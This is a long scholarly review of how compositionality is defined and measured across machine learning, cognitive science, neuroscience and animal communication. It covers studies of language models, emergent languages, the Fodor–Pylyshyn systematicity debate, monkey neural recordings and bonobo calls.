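The larger models had to answer questions such as "birth year of the author of 1984". Lu and colleagues kept only cases where the model could answer both simpler questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They subtracted the average vector for similar prompts so that shared topics wouldn't dominate the angles. When they grouped the questions for Llama-3.2-3B by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so the relationship is weaker for single questions. Even so, interference identified failures better than the model's overall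 error rate did. Interference also predicted which facts models could recall in English but not in another language, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

This is better evidence for a link than homomorphism error provides, because the predictions use only the parts and hold across several tasks. It supports the part of Uselis and colleagues' theorem that requires the directions for different factors to be at right angles. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether a model builds the vector for the whole from those parts, or change the angles in a trained model to see whether its errors changed.

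### A hundred pairs of agents

Andreas tested the link between compositional representations and compositional behaviour with 100 pairs of agents, each starting from different random weights. A speaker saw two objects, such as a red circle and a blue triangle, and sent a string of symbols from which a listener had to reconstruct both. Partly correct answers earned partial rewards. Training left out a third of the possible object pairs.

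Languages with lower tree reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training and test rewards (r = 0.50), but this is not clear support for the link because they also earned lower rewards (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many low-error languages were trivial, like Code C. These have almost no generalisation gap because the listener does equally badly on familiar and new objects.

Trivial languages don't fully explain these correlations. Among pairs that earned more than 0.5 on new objects, error still had a correlation of 0.38 with reward, and its correlation with the gap was 0.6. Languages could also do fairly well without a low error. Andreas found two with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 that earned test rewards of 0.61 and 0.59.

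### Other invented languages

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) varied the number of attributes, values and symbols in a reconstruction game. In each setting, they correlated accuracy on held-out objects with topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. At least one correlation was significant at the 1% level in only 4 of 141 settings. With three tests per setting, or 423 in total, we would expect about four significant results by chance.

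These tests could easily have missed a real relationship. Most settings had ten or fewer training runs, and a rank correlation across ten runs has to be about 0.8 to reach that level of significance. The individual languages show more convincingly that low scores didn't prevent generalisation. Among those with over 98% accuracy on new objects in one setting, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

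Across all settings, agents were more than 80% accurate on new objects in 90% of cases where their language scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, compared with 11% of cases where it scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. The 11% figure may partly reflect the settings, because agents generalised much better when there were many possible objects, and pooling the settings mixes this effect with the effect of the language.

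*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) cites a re-analysis by Conklin and Smith that attributes the missing correlation to topographic similarity itself. This fits Conklin's argument that the usual scores penalise harmless variation. The paper also reports that adults and networks generalise better after learning a more compositional language. That finding concerns the language a learner receives, which may differ in structure from the representations the learner forms.

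Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, object that Chaabouni and colleagues' test was too easy. The agents were trained on a random 90% of combinations, so each value appeared with many others. Auersperger and Pecina used objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values, but included one value, 0, in only three training examples. They tested the agents on the other combinations containing 0. The table compares the standard agents with agents whose architecture had already worked well on SCAN.

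| | Standard agents | Modified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary new combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on new combinations with 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with low scores on both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity succeeded on the harder test, and many runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. It is hard to tell whether it is necessary, because the modified architecture may have caused both the high scores and the success.

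They have better evidence that compositional messages aren't sufficient for generalisation. In a separate experiment, they wrote perfectly compositional messages by hand and trained only the listener. On new combinations with 0, the standard listener was 44% accurate and the modified one was 100% accurate. Both listeners received the same messages, so the difference came entirely from how they processed them.

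Whether a compositional code helps also depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) found that hand-made non-compositional languages could be at least as easy to learn as compositional ones and could generalise at least as well. Suppose a listener has to report a shape and whether the two digits of Code A would differ. Code B gives one answer per digit, whereas a listener using Code A would have to compare the digits to get the second answer.

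Some tasks don't reward structure. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that when a listener only has to pick the right object from randomly chosen candidates, a code can be optimal even if objects that share a message have nothing in common. If two messages each cover two of the four coloured shapes, the listener has to guess only when both candidates have the same message. This is equally likely whether one message covers both red shapes or the red circle and the blue square.

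In their experiments with pictures of shapes, agents trained on this game picked the right object 62% of the time, with an average topographic similarity of 0.09. Agents trained to reconstruct the picture had a higher similarity, 0.34, but picked the right object only 32% of the time. These results measure performance in the game, not success on new combinations, but they show that higher topographic similarity doesn't necessarily come with better performance.

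### Adjectives and nouns in language models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared answers with internal states in twelve language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. These models are small and old by current standards. The study used three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
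- PLANE asks which inferences carry over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- CompComb asks whether a compound names a kind of the thing in its second half. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

The models' performance varied widely. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on AddOne from 78.0 to 18.0, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors predicted the correct answers to AddOne and PLANE better than chance, and comparing the vectors also distinguished the compounds in CompComb. These internal results changed little with model size or tuning.

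Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but don't reliably use them. However, the low scores may simply come from models giving the same answer every time. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if the two answers were equally common. Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which fits a model always giving one answer that is right about 85% of the time. If a model's default answer changed, its score could change a lot even if it still combined adjectives and nouns in the same way.

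The internal evidence has a similar weakness. A classifier could learn that "alleged" usually blocks an inference and "new" usually doesn't, without any information about how the model combined the adjective with the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether the models use the information it detects. The study shows that the two kinds of measurement can disagree, but not that the models had compositional representations and failed to use them.

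### Why the two might come apart

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, which stores a separate vector for every word. Suppose training makes "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equal "queen". This relationship holds because the words appear in related contexts, and word2vec does not compute the vector for "queen" from the other three. If the training text never contained "queen", nothing would make the vector for "queen" fit the pattern.

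A network that processes whole sentences isn't a lookup table, so it is unclear how far the analogy extends. If the analogy holds, DISCOVER could find regular structure in every familiar sentence even though the network couldn't produce that structure for a new one. Practice on a failed combination might then teach the network only that combination. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* raises this concern about meta-learning.

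The network may also have a good representation that its later layers spoil. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this by supplying the representation themselves. Their network received a horizontal and a vertical position, encoded by separate units, and had to draw a blurred spot there. The training images included every horizontal and every vertical position but no spots in a central square.

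When asked for a spot in the square, the network usually drew several spots. It seemed to combine memorised images that shared the requested horizontal position with others that shared the vertical one. Measurements showed that the two positions became increasingly mixed through successive layers. The network generalised well when changes to its architecture or training data forced it to convert each position into image form before combining them. McCoy and colleagues' explanation can't account for the original failure, because the input was perfectly structured even for the missing positions.

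Vegner and colleagues describe a similar 2024 result by Kobayashi and colleagues. A Transformer had to work out hidden variables from examples and apply them to new inputs. The researchers could read the variables from its internal vectors, but the model failed on new combinations until they added a component that took those variables as input.

The way networks learn can also cause failure even if nothing mixes the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which learn from fixed similarities between inputs and approximate some neural networks. They assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, the model's output is then

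- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) for a combination from training
- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) for a new combination

The term f₁₂ lets the model memorise any training answer, but it contributes nothing to new combinations. The model can therefore generalise only if the correct answer is a sum of one term per part. It cannot learn the rule behind Code B's second digit, or infer that A and C are equivalent because both are equivalent to B.

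Even when addition is the right rule, the model may store part of each answer in f₁₂. For example, it might learn an answer of 10 as 4 + 4 + 2. A new combination of parts that each contribute 4 would then produce 8 instead of the correct 10. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They found the same kinds of failure in convolutional networks and vision Transformers, so separate representations of the parts don't guarantee success in those models either.

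### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test McCoy and colleagues' explanation, researchers would have to withhold some filler-role pairs from the network's training, not only from DISCOVER's. Suppose "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the network makes mistakes when the word is an object. Researchers could fit DISCOVER's equation to familiar sentences and use it to calculate the expected vector for a sentence with "hedgehog" as object. They could then compare this vector with the one the network produces, and give the calculated vector to the network's later layers to see whether those layers produce the correct answer.

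| Network's own vector | Answer from the calculated vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the calculated one | Correct | The network can't build the representation for the new pair |
| Close to the calculated one | Wrong | The later layers can't use the representation |
| Far from the calculated one | Wrong | Both steps fail |

The experiment would also need pairs that the network was trained on but that weren't used to fit the equation. If the equation predicted their vectors badly, its prediction for "hedgehog" would mean little. If it predicted them well, the size of its errors would show what counts as close. Nobody seems to have run this version of the test.

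It would locate the failure, but it wouldn't show that better representations cause better generalisation. To test this, researchers could repeat An and Du's training experiment using the network's own vector for the whole phrase, rescaled so that the network can't lower the penalty by shrinking its vectors. Control networks would receive an equally strong penalty based on mismatched phrases. If only the matched penalty improved accuracy on new combinations, compositional structure would be the likely cause.

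Both groups would need the same training data, because varied data could produce both compositional structure and good generalisation. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), vision models lost 27% to 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations, but they generalised better when training covered a wider range of concepts, even with the number of images fixed. Researchers could repeat the comparison at several levels of variety. If the matched penalty helped only when the data were narrow, compositional structure might be one way to compensate for missing examples rather than something every successful network needs.

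## What the formal definitions keep and lose of the idea in cognitive science

The "hedgehog" experiment could show whether one network builds and uses compositional representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to answer the broader question of why any mind that can think one thought can also think certain others. Most of the formal definitions don't address that question. Several also have trouble with features of language and thought that linguists and psychologists regard as ordinary.

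### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn had an argument from productivity too, but they were willing to set it aside. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, could reply that people can't really handle unlimited nesting, as anyone can confirm by reading "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other nested sentences are easy, such as the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred an argument that didn't depend on unlimited ability:

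1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. Thinking a thought means being in a state that represents it. Connectionists accept this too.
3. The capacity for one of these representations therefore comes with the capacity for the other, and something has to explain why.
4. The best explanation is that both representations have the same parts in the same kind of structure, that each part contributes about the same meaning to both, and that mental processes respond to the structure.
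5. Connectionist networks have no such structure. Their representations amount to a list, and any collection of items can form a list.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a huge phrase book. Someone could learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary has gaps like this, since a person can know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", but nobody's grasp of their native grammar does. They make a similar point about inference, where minds don't seem to have such gaps either. A network could infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that two or four people, including John, went there, but not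 from one about three, or it could draw such conclusions only from premises it had acquired on a Tuesday.

They also extended the premise to animals, with less evidence. They were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. The matching tasks that some animals solved by responding to variety show how hard such a bet is to settle.

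A connectionist could build only networks that can represent both of two related thoughts or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw this and replied that the theory must also specify a mechanism that enforces the rule, which is a much stronger demand than passing a test. If one network handles every new combination and another of the same kind, trained differently, handles only half of them, their shared architecture doesn't explain the first one's success. *Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one.

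In 1994, Robert Hadley restated the challenge as three levels of learner ability, which Vegner and colleagues use to classify modern benchmarks. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations as long as each word appears in a position it has occupied before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner handles words in positions that are new for them, which Hadley considered closest to what people do. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random division tests only the weak level. Even with 98% of the commands held back from training, each test command without a conjunction still appears in the training set about eight times on average, presumably as part of longer commands. The levels make claims about behaviour much clearer, but showing that a learner has reached the highest level does not explain why it succeeds.

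### Smolensky's reply

Most replies to the argument attack the fifth premise. Smolensky's tensor product representations give networks a kind of structure, because the vector for "Jack loves Jill" is a sum of fillers bound to roles. A network that can build this vector can build the one for "Jill loves Jack" from the same fillers and roles. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) adds that such a network does not merely implement a classical symbol system. Its composition is only functional, in van Gelder's sense, since the vector for Jack need not appear in the sum.

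One of the two objections Fodor and McLaughlin raised in 1990 was that a vector can be broken into a sum in endlessly many ways, so nothing makes Jack, loving and Jill its real parts. Guarini replies that a classical system has the same problem, because something has to make it divide the sentence at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

In their other objection, they again demand a mechanism. Smolensky can wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but the architecture "equally permits" a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a category for this to mean much. When an architecture binds fillers to roles by tensor products, the available fillers and roles fix which combinations it can represent, so the architecture does affect systematicity.

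This seems a good answer for networks designed to compute tensor products, but it is less helpful for ordinary trained networks. McCoy and colleagues found that these ordinary networks often learn something close to a tensor product representation, but nobody has shown that training must produce one.

Classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Suppose a grammar has separate categories for subjects and objects, with "John" only in the first and "the girl" only in the second. Its sentences have parts and structure, yet it generates "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because they assume that both expressions are noun phrases and that the same rule accepts any noun phrase in either position. For both types of architecture, the guarantee comes from an assumption about a particular system, not from the architecture in general.

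Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, object to tensor products for a different reason. They argue that a brain that used multiplication for binding couldn't achieve human compositionality. In their example, a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin resemble each other because both are fuzzy. If "fuzzy" is a role r, and the cactus and the penguin are fillers f₁ and f₂, the similarity of the two products is

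(f₁ ⊗ r) · (f₂ ⊗ r) = (f₁ · f₂)(r · r)

When the vectors for cactus and penguin are at right angles, f₁ · f₂ is zero, so the whole expression is zero despite the shared role. A later layer could still recover the role by unbinding, so the objection is strongest against theories in which the mind generalises by comparing whole vectors.

Smolensky later argued, with McCoy and colleagues in *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), that minds need both compositionality and continuity. A continuous system can extend what it has learned about "lock" to "fasten", because the two words have similar vectors, but may fail on "lockable". A symbolic system handles "lockable" easily but treats "lock" and "fasten" as unrelated symbols. Smolensky and colleagues tested the idea on networks that copied lists of five digits. Training left out every list in which any digit matched its position, such as a 1 in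 first place, so the test required pairs of filler (digit) and role (position) that the networks had never seen. Networks with more built-in compositional structure did better with less data. From least structure to most, they were an older recurrent network, a Transformer and a Transformer with tensor products. In these networks, the enforcing mechanism is partly the engineers' choice of architecture.

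### Which definitions could meet the demand

The homomorphism equation can't explain systematicity, because it applies only to expressions that exist. A language that can express "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John" could still satisfy it. Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity also describe only the representations a system already has. A behavioural test can show that a system is systematic, but it doesn't explain why.

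Symmetry comes closer, because if a network's design guarantees that swapping two names in the input swaps them in the output and changes nothing else, the network can't get a sentence right and its swapped version wrong. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem offers a similar guarantee for systems that have the right composition function and suitable training data. A theory of the human mind would still need an account of how evolution or learning produced the symmetry or the composition function.

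The compression definition suggests one way systematicity might arise without being stipulated. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a simple meaning function that fits its data well should extend to new sentences, and that this explains the link between compositionality and systematicity. A rule with arbitrary gaps usually takes longer to state than one without them, because the gaps have to be listed, so a learner that favoured short descriptions would tend to become systematic. But their score describes a finished representation, not the learner that produced it, and a tendency is weaker than the near-universal law Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A tendency may be enough, though, because human systematicity may not be a strict law either. People who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" don't all understand "within a watch".

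### Idioms and words that change with context

Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle requires each word to make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs, and only insofar as the language is systematic. They never claimed that natural languages are perfectly compositional. Idioms fit this principle quite well. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", and the idiom doesn't support new combinations either. "The man kicked over the bucket", for example, has only its literal meaning.

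Words that change with their context are more troublesome, because they are so common. Gilbert Ryle, as Russin and colleagues recount, thought that looking for a single contribution that a word makes to every sentence was a dead end. Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that others overestimated the problem, and they had two ways of explaining examples away:

- Some words are ambiguous. "Chicken" is an animal in "feed the chicken" and food in "chicken to eat". If the phrase "feed the" could turn food into an animal, "feed the veal" would make sense too.
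- Some words have a constant meaning with a gap in it. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but "good" always means roughly "answering to the relevant interest in such things". This is why people know that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

Smolensky took the opposite view, using coffee as his example. Comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" should give a representation of coffee. Comparing a tree or a man with and without coffee would give a different one, so there would be no single vector for coffee, only a family of similar ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that similarity isn't enough for reasoning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Requiring both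 relations to be transitive wouldn't help, because "furrier than" is also transitive, and nothing follows from combining it with "slower than".

The objection shows that something about "slower than" has to stay constant, but not that everything does. Each vector for coffee could be the sum of a shared component and a smaller, context-dependent one, and inference could rely on the shared component. The "ideal words" that Trager and colleagues computed for CLIP are averages over many contexts, and the remaining error measures how much the contexts matter. An R² of 0.5 would fit a mixture of the two views, but it wouldn't settle the dispute because it wouldn't show which part of the vector the system uses for reasoning.

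### Fake guns and pet fish

The simplest way for an adjective to combine with a noun is conjunction: something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and a cow. "Fake" doesn't work like this, since a fake gun isn't a gun. This rules out any definition on which the whole must be the overlap of its parts, but it is consistent with the homomorphism equation. In Montague's approach, "fake" can stand for a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns a new meaning. Even addition might work if the step from "gun" to "fake gun" were the same as the step from "passport" to "fake passport". But the step probably varies. A fake gun has the shape of a gun but can't fire, while a fake smile is still a movement of the mouth but lacks the feeling behind it. The function then has to include knowledge about guns and smiles, and the more knowledge it includes, the more it resembles a lookup table.

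Concepts raise a similar problem even when conjunction works. In 1981, the psychologists Osherson and Smith pointed out that a guppy is a poor example of a pet or of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. If people rated a guppy's typicality as 0.4 for pets and 0.5 for fish, a standard rule of the time would give it the lower rating, 0.4, as a pet fish, but people would rate it far higher. No rule that keeps the combined rating at or below the ratings for the parts can produce this result.

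Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later used the pet fish to argue that concepts can't be prototypes (typical instances or lists of typical features), because concepts must be compositional to explain systematicity and prototypes aren't. A psychologist could reply that people build the prototype of a pet fish from their prototypes of pets and fish, together with what they know about keeping fish. Anyone who has the two concepts can work out that a pet fish is a fish and a pet, but they also need to know something about aquariums to work out that it is probably small and colourful.

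A formal measure can't settle this argument, because its result depends on what the representations encode. "Pet fish" may be perfectly compositional if a model's vector encodes only which categories a thing belongs to, but it may have a large error if the vector also encodes typical features. The vectors that Andreas used for noun compounds are based on the words that occur near each phrase, so "pet fish" could end up close to "guppy" regardless of the vectors for "pet" and "fish".

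### Local and global composition in translation

Translation systems need to ignore context in some places and use it in others. In 2022, Dankers and colleagues tested whether Transformers that translated English into Dutch could do both, adapting three of Hupkes and colleagues' five tests. The models were too global with sentences joined by "and": changing one sentence often changed the translation of the other, although its meaning had stayed the same. They were too local with idioms, especially early in training, when they translated them word for word. Dankers and colleagues concluded that tests for natural language shouldn't treat strictly local composition as the ideal.

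These translation models were modest by today's standards, so their error rates are only of historical interest. Another 2022 study, by Dankers and other colleagues, found that when such a model translated an idiom by its meaning, it processed the idiom's words more as a unit and exchanged less information between them and the rest of the sentence. In the same year, Liu and Neubig found that a simple linear formula could predict a language model's vector for a phrase with some accuracy from the vectors for its parts. Contrary to what they expected, the predictions were mostly no worse for phrases that people judge less compositional. A close fit to a local formula may therefore be weak evidence that a phrase's meaning is compositional.

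Programs that follow explicit rules have trouble with ordinary text too. Donatelli and Koller report that even the largest handwritten grammars could analyse only about 85% of the sentences in a collection of news text. Some of the more successful compositional programs let words contribute nothing to the meaning.

### Degrees and kinds

Fodor and Pylyshyn treated the compositionality of a language as a matter of degree, since they were unsure how compositional natural languages are, but they treated the architecture of the mind as a matter of kind. These positions are compatible because a language can have a few irregular phrases even if all the minds that use it process structure in the same way.

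Most of the graded measures treat compositionality as a matter of both kind and degree. Code B has an average tree reconstruction error of 0.5 if messages combine by addition and 0 if they combine by exclusive-or, so it isn't half as compositional as Code A in any general sense. The error measures how well a code fits one kind of composition, which the evaluator has to choose first. Hadley's levels also differ in kind, because no number of successes at the weak level amounts to a success at the strong level.

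Elmoznino and colleagues try to avoid the choice by putting every kind on one scale, the ratio of two description lengths. Dependence on context lowers a language's score but doesn't disqualify it, which is an attractive way to treat mild cases. But two systems with equal scores could differ in kind, for instance if one had a simple rule with many small errors and the other a complicated rule with none.

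### Geometry in neural recordings

Neuroscientists have developed their own measures. In a 2020 study, Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex while monkeys responded to images. A monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button, and only some correct responses earned a reward. The correct responses and rewards depended on which of two contexts was in effect, which made eight conditions in total. The experimenters switched between contexts without any signal.

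Training a linear classifier to decode the context from the neurons' activity shows only that the activity contains that information. Bernardi and colleagues used a harder test called cross-condition generalisation, in which they trained the classifier on some conditions and tested it on the others. It can succeed only if the difference between contexts is similar in both sets of conditions. A related measure, the parallelism score, is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which activity moves when the context changes in one condition and the corresponding direction in another. Bernardi and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could learn each of the 35 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups of four.

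The three codes for coloured shapes show what the first two measures detect. Here each message is a point with two coordinates.

| Test | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn colour from circles, test on squares | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Learn shape from red objects, test on blue ones | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Parallelism for colour | 1 | −1 | undefined |
| Parallelism for shape | 1 | 0 | undefined |

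In Code B, the second digit is 1 for both blue circles and red squares, so a classifier that learns colour from circles gets every square wrong. The first digit gives the shape, and a classifier trained on all four objects would learn this. But among the red objects both digits change with shape, so a classifier trained only on those gives the digits equal weight, and both blue objects fall exactly on its boundary. The test therefore measures whether a learner with limited experience would learn the right direction. Code C scores at chance, so this measure, unlike tree reconstruction error, doesn't reward an empty code.

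Bernardi and colleagues found that the neurons represented several variables in a form that generalised across conditions, while a linear classifier could still learn many other divisions of those conditions. In Code A, by contrast, a linear classifier can't separate the red circle and blue square from the other two objects. The brain's geometry was regular enough to support generalisation, but its irregularities kept other distinctions available.

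Parallelism is close to the additive structure that Trager and colleagues measured in CLIP. With two factors of two values each, the interaction term is zero exactly when changing one factor moves the vector by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the value of the other factor. Parallelism is measured with cosines, which ignore the amount, so it is slightly more lenient. Like the test for additive structure, it doesn't involve order or nesting. Bernardi and colleagues described their finding as abstraction.

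They withheld conditions from the classifier, but the monkeys had practised all of them, just as McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from an equation and not from the network. Later work links the geometry to behaviour more directly. In 2024, Courellis and colleagues recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients during a task in which the rules for all the images changed together. Patients could use feedback about one image to infer that the rules for the others had changed. The hippocampus was the only recorded area that represented several variables in the generalising format, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. Patients who learned from verbal instructions developed a similar geometry. This is better evidence that the structure matters for reasoning, though it is still a correlation.

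In 2022, Ito and colleagues applied similar measures to brain scans taken during tasks that combined logical, sensory and motor rules. Early sensory areas represented sensory rules in a format that generalised, and motor areas did the same for motor rules, so whether a representation generalises depends on the variable and the brain area examined.

### Bonobo calls

Researchers who study animals often distinguish two kinds of composition. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) call a combination trivial if its meaning is the sum of the meanings of its parts, and nontrivial if one part modifies the other. In Smithsonian Magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate*, the example of a trivial combination is "blond dancer", which means someone who is blond and a dancer. "Bad dancer" is nontrivial because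 it doesn't mean a bad person who dances.

Researchers can't ask bonobos what their calls mean, so Berthet and colleagues used methods from distributional semantics, which infers a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. According to *Structure without semantics*, a critique of the study, the data consist of 735 observations of calls, each recording which of 336 features of the circumstances were present. In 170 of the observations, two single calls occurred within two seconds of each other, and these count as combinations.

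The features determine each call's position on a map, where calls that occur in similar circumstances are close together. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* describes a similar method for chimpanzees, in which researchers measure the distance from a combination to each single call in the repertoire. One combination, a "ho" followed by a grunt, was equally far from those two calls and closer to them than to any others. The researchers interpret its meaning as the two calls' meanings added together.

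A combination of two bonobo calls counted as nontrivially compositional if it meant more than one would expect from adding the two calls together. Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that four combinations were compositional and that three of these met the stricter criterion. One of the three was a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use in sensitive social situations such as sex or displays of dominance. Each of the seven common call types appeared in at least one of the four combinations.

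The definition requires one call to modify the other, and a departure from the sum doesn't establish that. The meaning of "kick the bucket" also departs from the sum of its parts, but "kick" doesn't modify "bucket". Closeness to the parts helps to exclude idioms, but it doesn't show modification either. The departure could also come from sampling error. Even if the 170 combinations were of only ten kinds, each kind would have an average of 17 observations from which to estimate 336 features. A noisy estimate will rarely equal the sum exactly, so the analysis has to rule out noise before it counts a departure as modification. *Structure without semantics* concludes that the study provides no evidence of compositionality.

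The pairs may be separate utterances rather than single expressions. Japanese great tits give an alert call followed by a call that recruits other birds, and listeners respond by mobbing a predator. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes an alternative analysis by Schlenker and colleagues, in which the two calls are separate, rather like "Danger!" and "Come here!" A listener who hears both from the same source can work out that mobbing is appropriate. Mobbing is more than a response to either call alone, so this reasoning might also produce a meaning beyond the sum of the two calls' meanings, without any composition.

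The order of calls could help decide between these accounts. Le Floch, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2026), in *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning*, suggest that both order and repetition may matter in sooty mangabeys, and a plain sum can't represent these effects. A more direct test for bonobos would be to play them recordings of combinations they never use and see whether the parts predict their responses. Until then, University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* seems premature in claiming that human ancestors already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. Even if the bonobo result holds, humans and bonobos could have developed the ability separately.

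The bonobo criterion also conflicts with much of machine learning, so a high score in one field can mean a low score in the other. Tree reconstruction error with addition is lowest when the whole is exactly the sum of its parts, which Berthet and colleagues would call trivial. The combinations they find most interesting would increase the error. Both groups use "compositional" correctly by their own definitions.

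### The definitions compared

The table compares the main definitions and measures on five points where they differ. A constant code, such as Code C, represents everything in the same way.

| Definition or measure | Who supplies the parts | Graded | Constant code | Context effects | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-preserving map | The grammar | No | Passes | Only through the meanings of the parts and the rule | Yes |
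| Tree reconstruction error | The evaluator | Yes | Perfect score | Only if the chosen function allows them | Yes |
| Topographic similarity | The evaluator, or a distance between meanings | Yes | Undefined | Usually lower the score | Only with a suitable distance |
| Fit to a tensor product (DISCOVER) | The evaluator, as fillers and roles | Yes | Vectors fit, but the decoder fails | Possible through the choice of roles | Possible through the choice of roles |
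| Separate subnetworks | The evaluator, as subroutines | Yes | No subroutine to find | Not tested | Not tested |
| Compression | Compression, in theory | Yes | Lowest score | Allowed, at a cost in bits | Yes |
| Computation graph | Whoever chooses the graph | Yes, through complexity | Lowest complexity | Allowed | Yes |
| Success on new combinations | The designer of the test | Yes | Depends on the task | Allowed if the right answers reflect them | Only if the test includes it |
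| Cross-condition generalisation | The experimenter | Yes | Chance | Usually lower the score | No |

Only the compression definition is meant to identify the parts without being given them, and nobody has yet tested whether it does so on a trained network. The treatment of constant codes is easier to fix, because an evaluator can combine almost any of these measures with a check that the representations distinguish the things they should. Context effects are harder to deal with, because the measures that penalise them are mostly the ones researchers can easily compute.

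### How to judge a definition

Elmoznino and colleagues hold that a definition of compositionality should agree with our intuitions, extend them in meaningful ways and be quantitatively consistent. Checking a definition against intuition works well for clear cases. Nearly everyone agrees that neither a constant representation nor an arbitrary lookup table is compositional, so a definition that counts either as compositional needs another condition.

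Intuition is less useful where the definitions conflict, as they do on Korbak and colleagues' entangled code. Intuitions about language are also hard to apply to vectors, and few people have a view on how the length of a word's vector should affect the score.

Others doubt that any evidence could confirm the principle. Vegner and colleagues agree with the linguists Janssen and Partee that it is a method for designing a syntax and a semantics together. On this view, a definition is good if it leads to useful theories, and a linguist and a neuroscientist could reasonably choose different definitions.

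There is a case for splitting the loose notion of compositionality into several. Russin and colleagues already separate the claim that the parts and their combination fix the meaning of the whole from the claim that people work out that meaning by combining the parts, a distinction that Evans's toy language illustrates. One could also separate the recovery of parts, regular effects of parts, binding, nesting, and success on new combinations. Each of these is easier to test than "compositionality", and a bonobo study and a CLIP study would no longer seem to contradict each other.

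Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that compositionality and systematicity might be aspects of a single phenomenon, and their argument depends on that connection. If researchers only define each property separately, they lose the hypothesis that one kind of structure explains several abilities. It is probably better to measure the properties separately and then test whether they are connected. Trained networks often show one property without another. For example, messages with low topographic similarity can still support accurate answers about new objects. The properties seem to occur together more often in people, but psychologists have rarely measured all of them in the same people on the same task.
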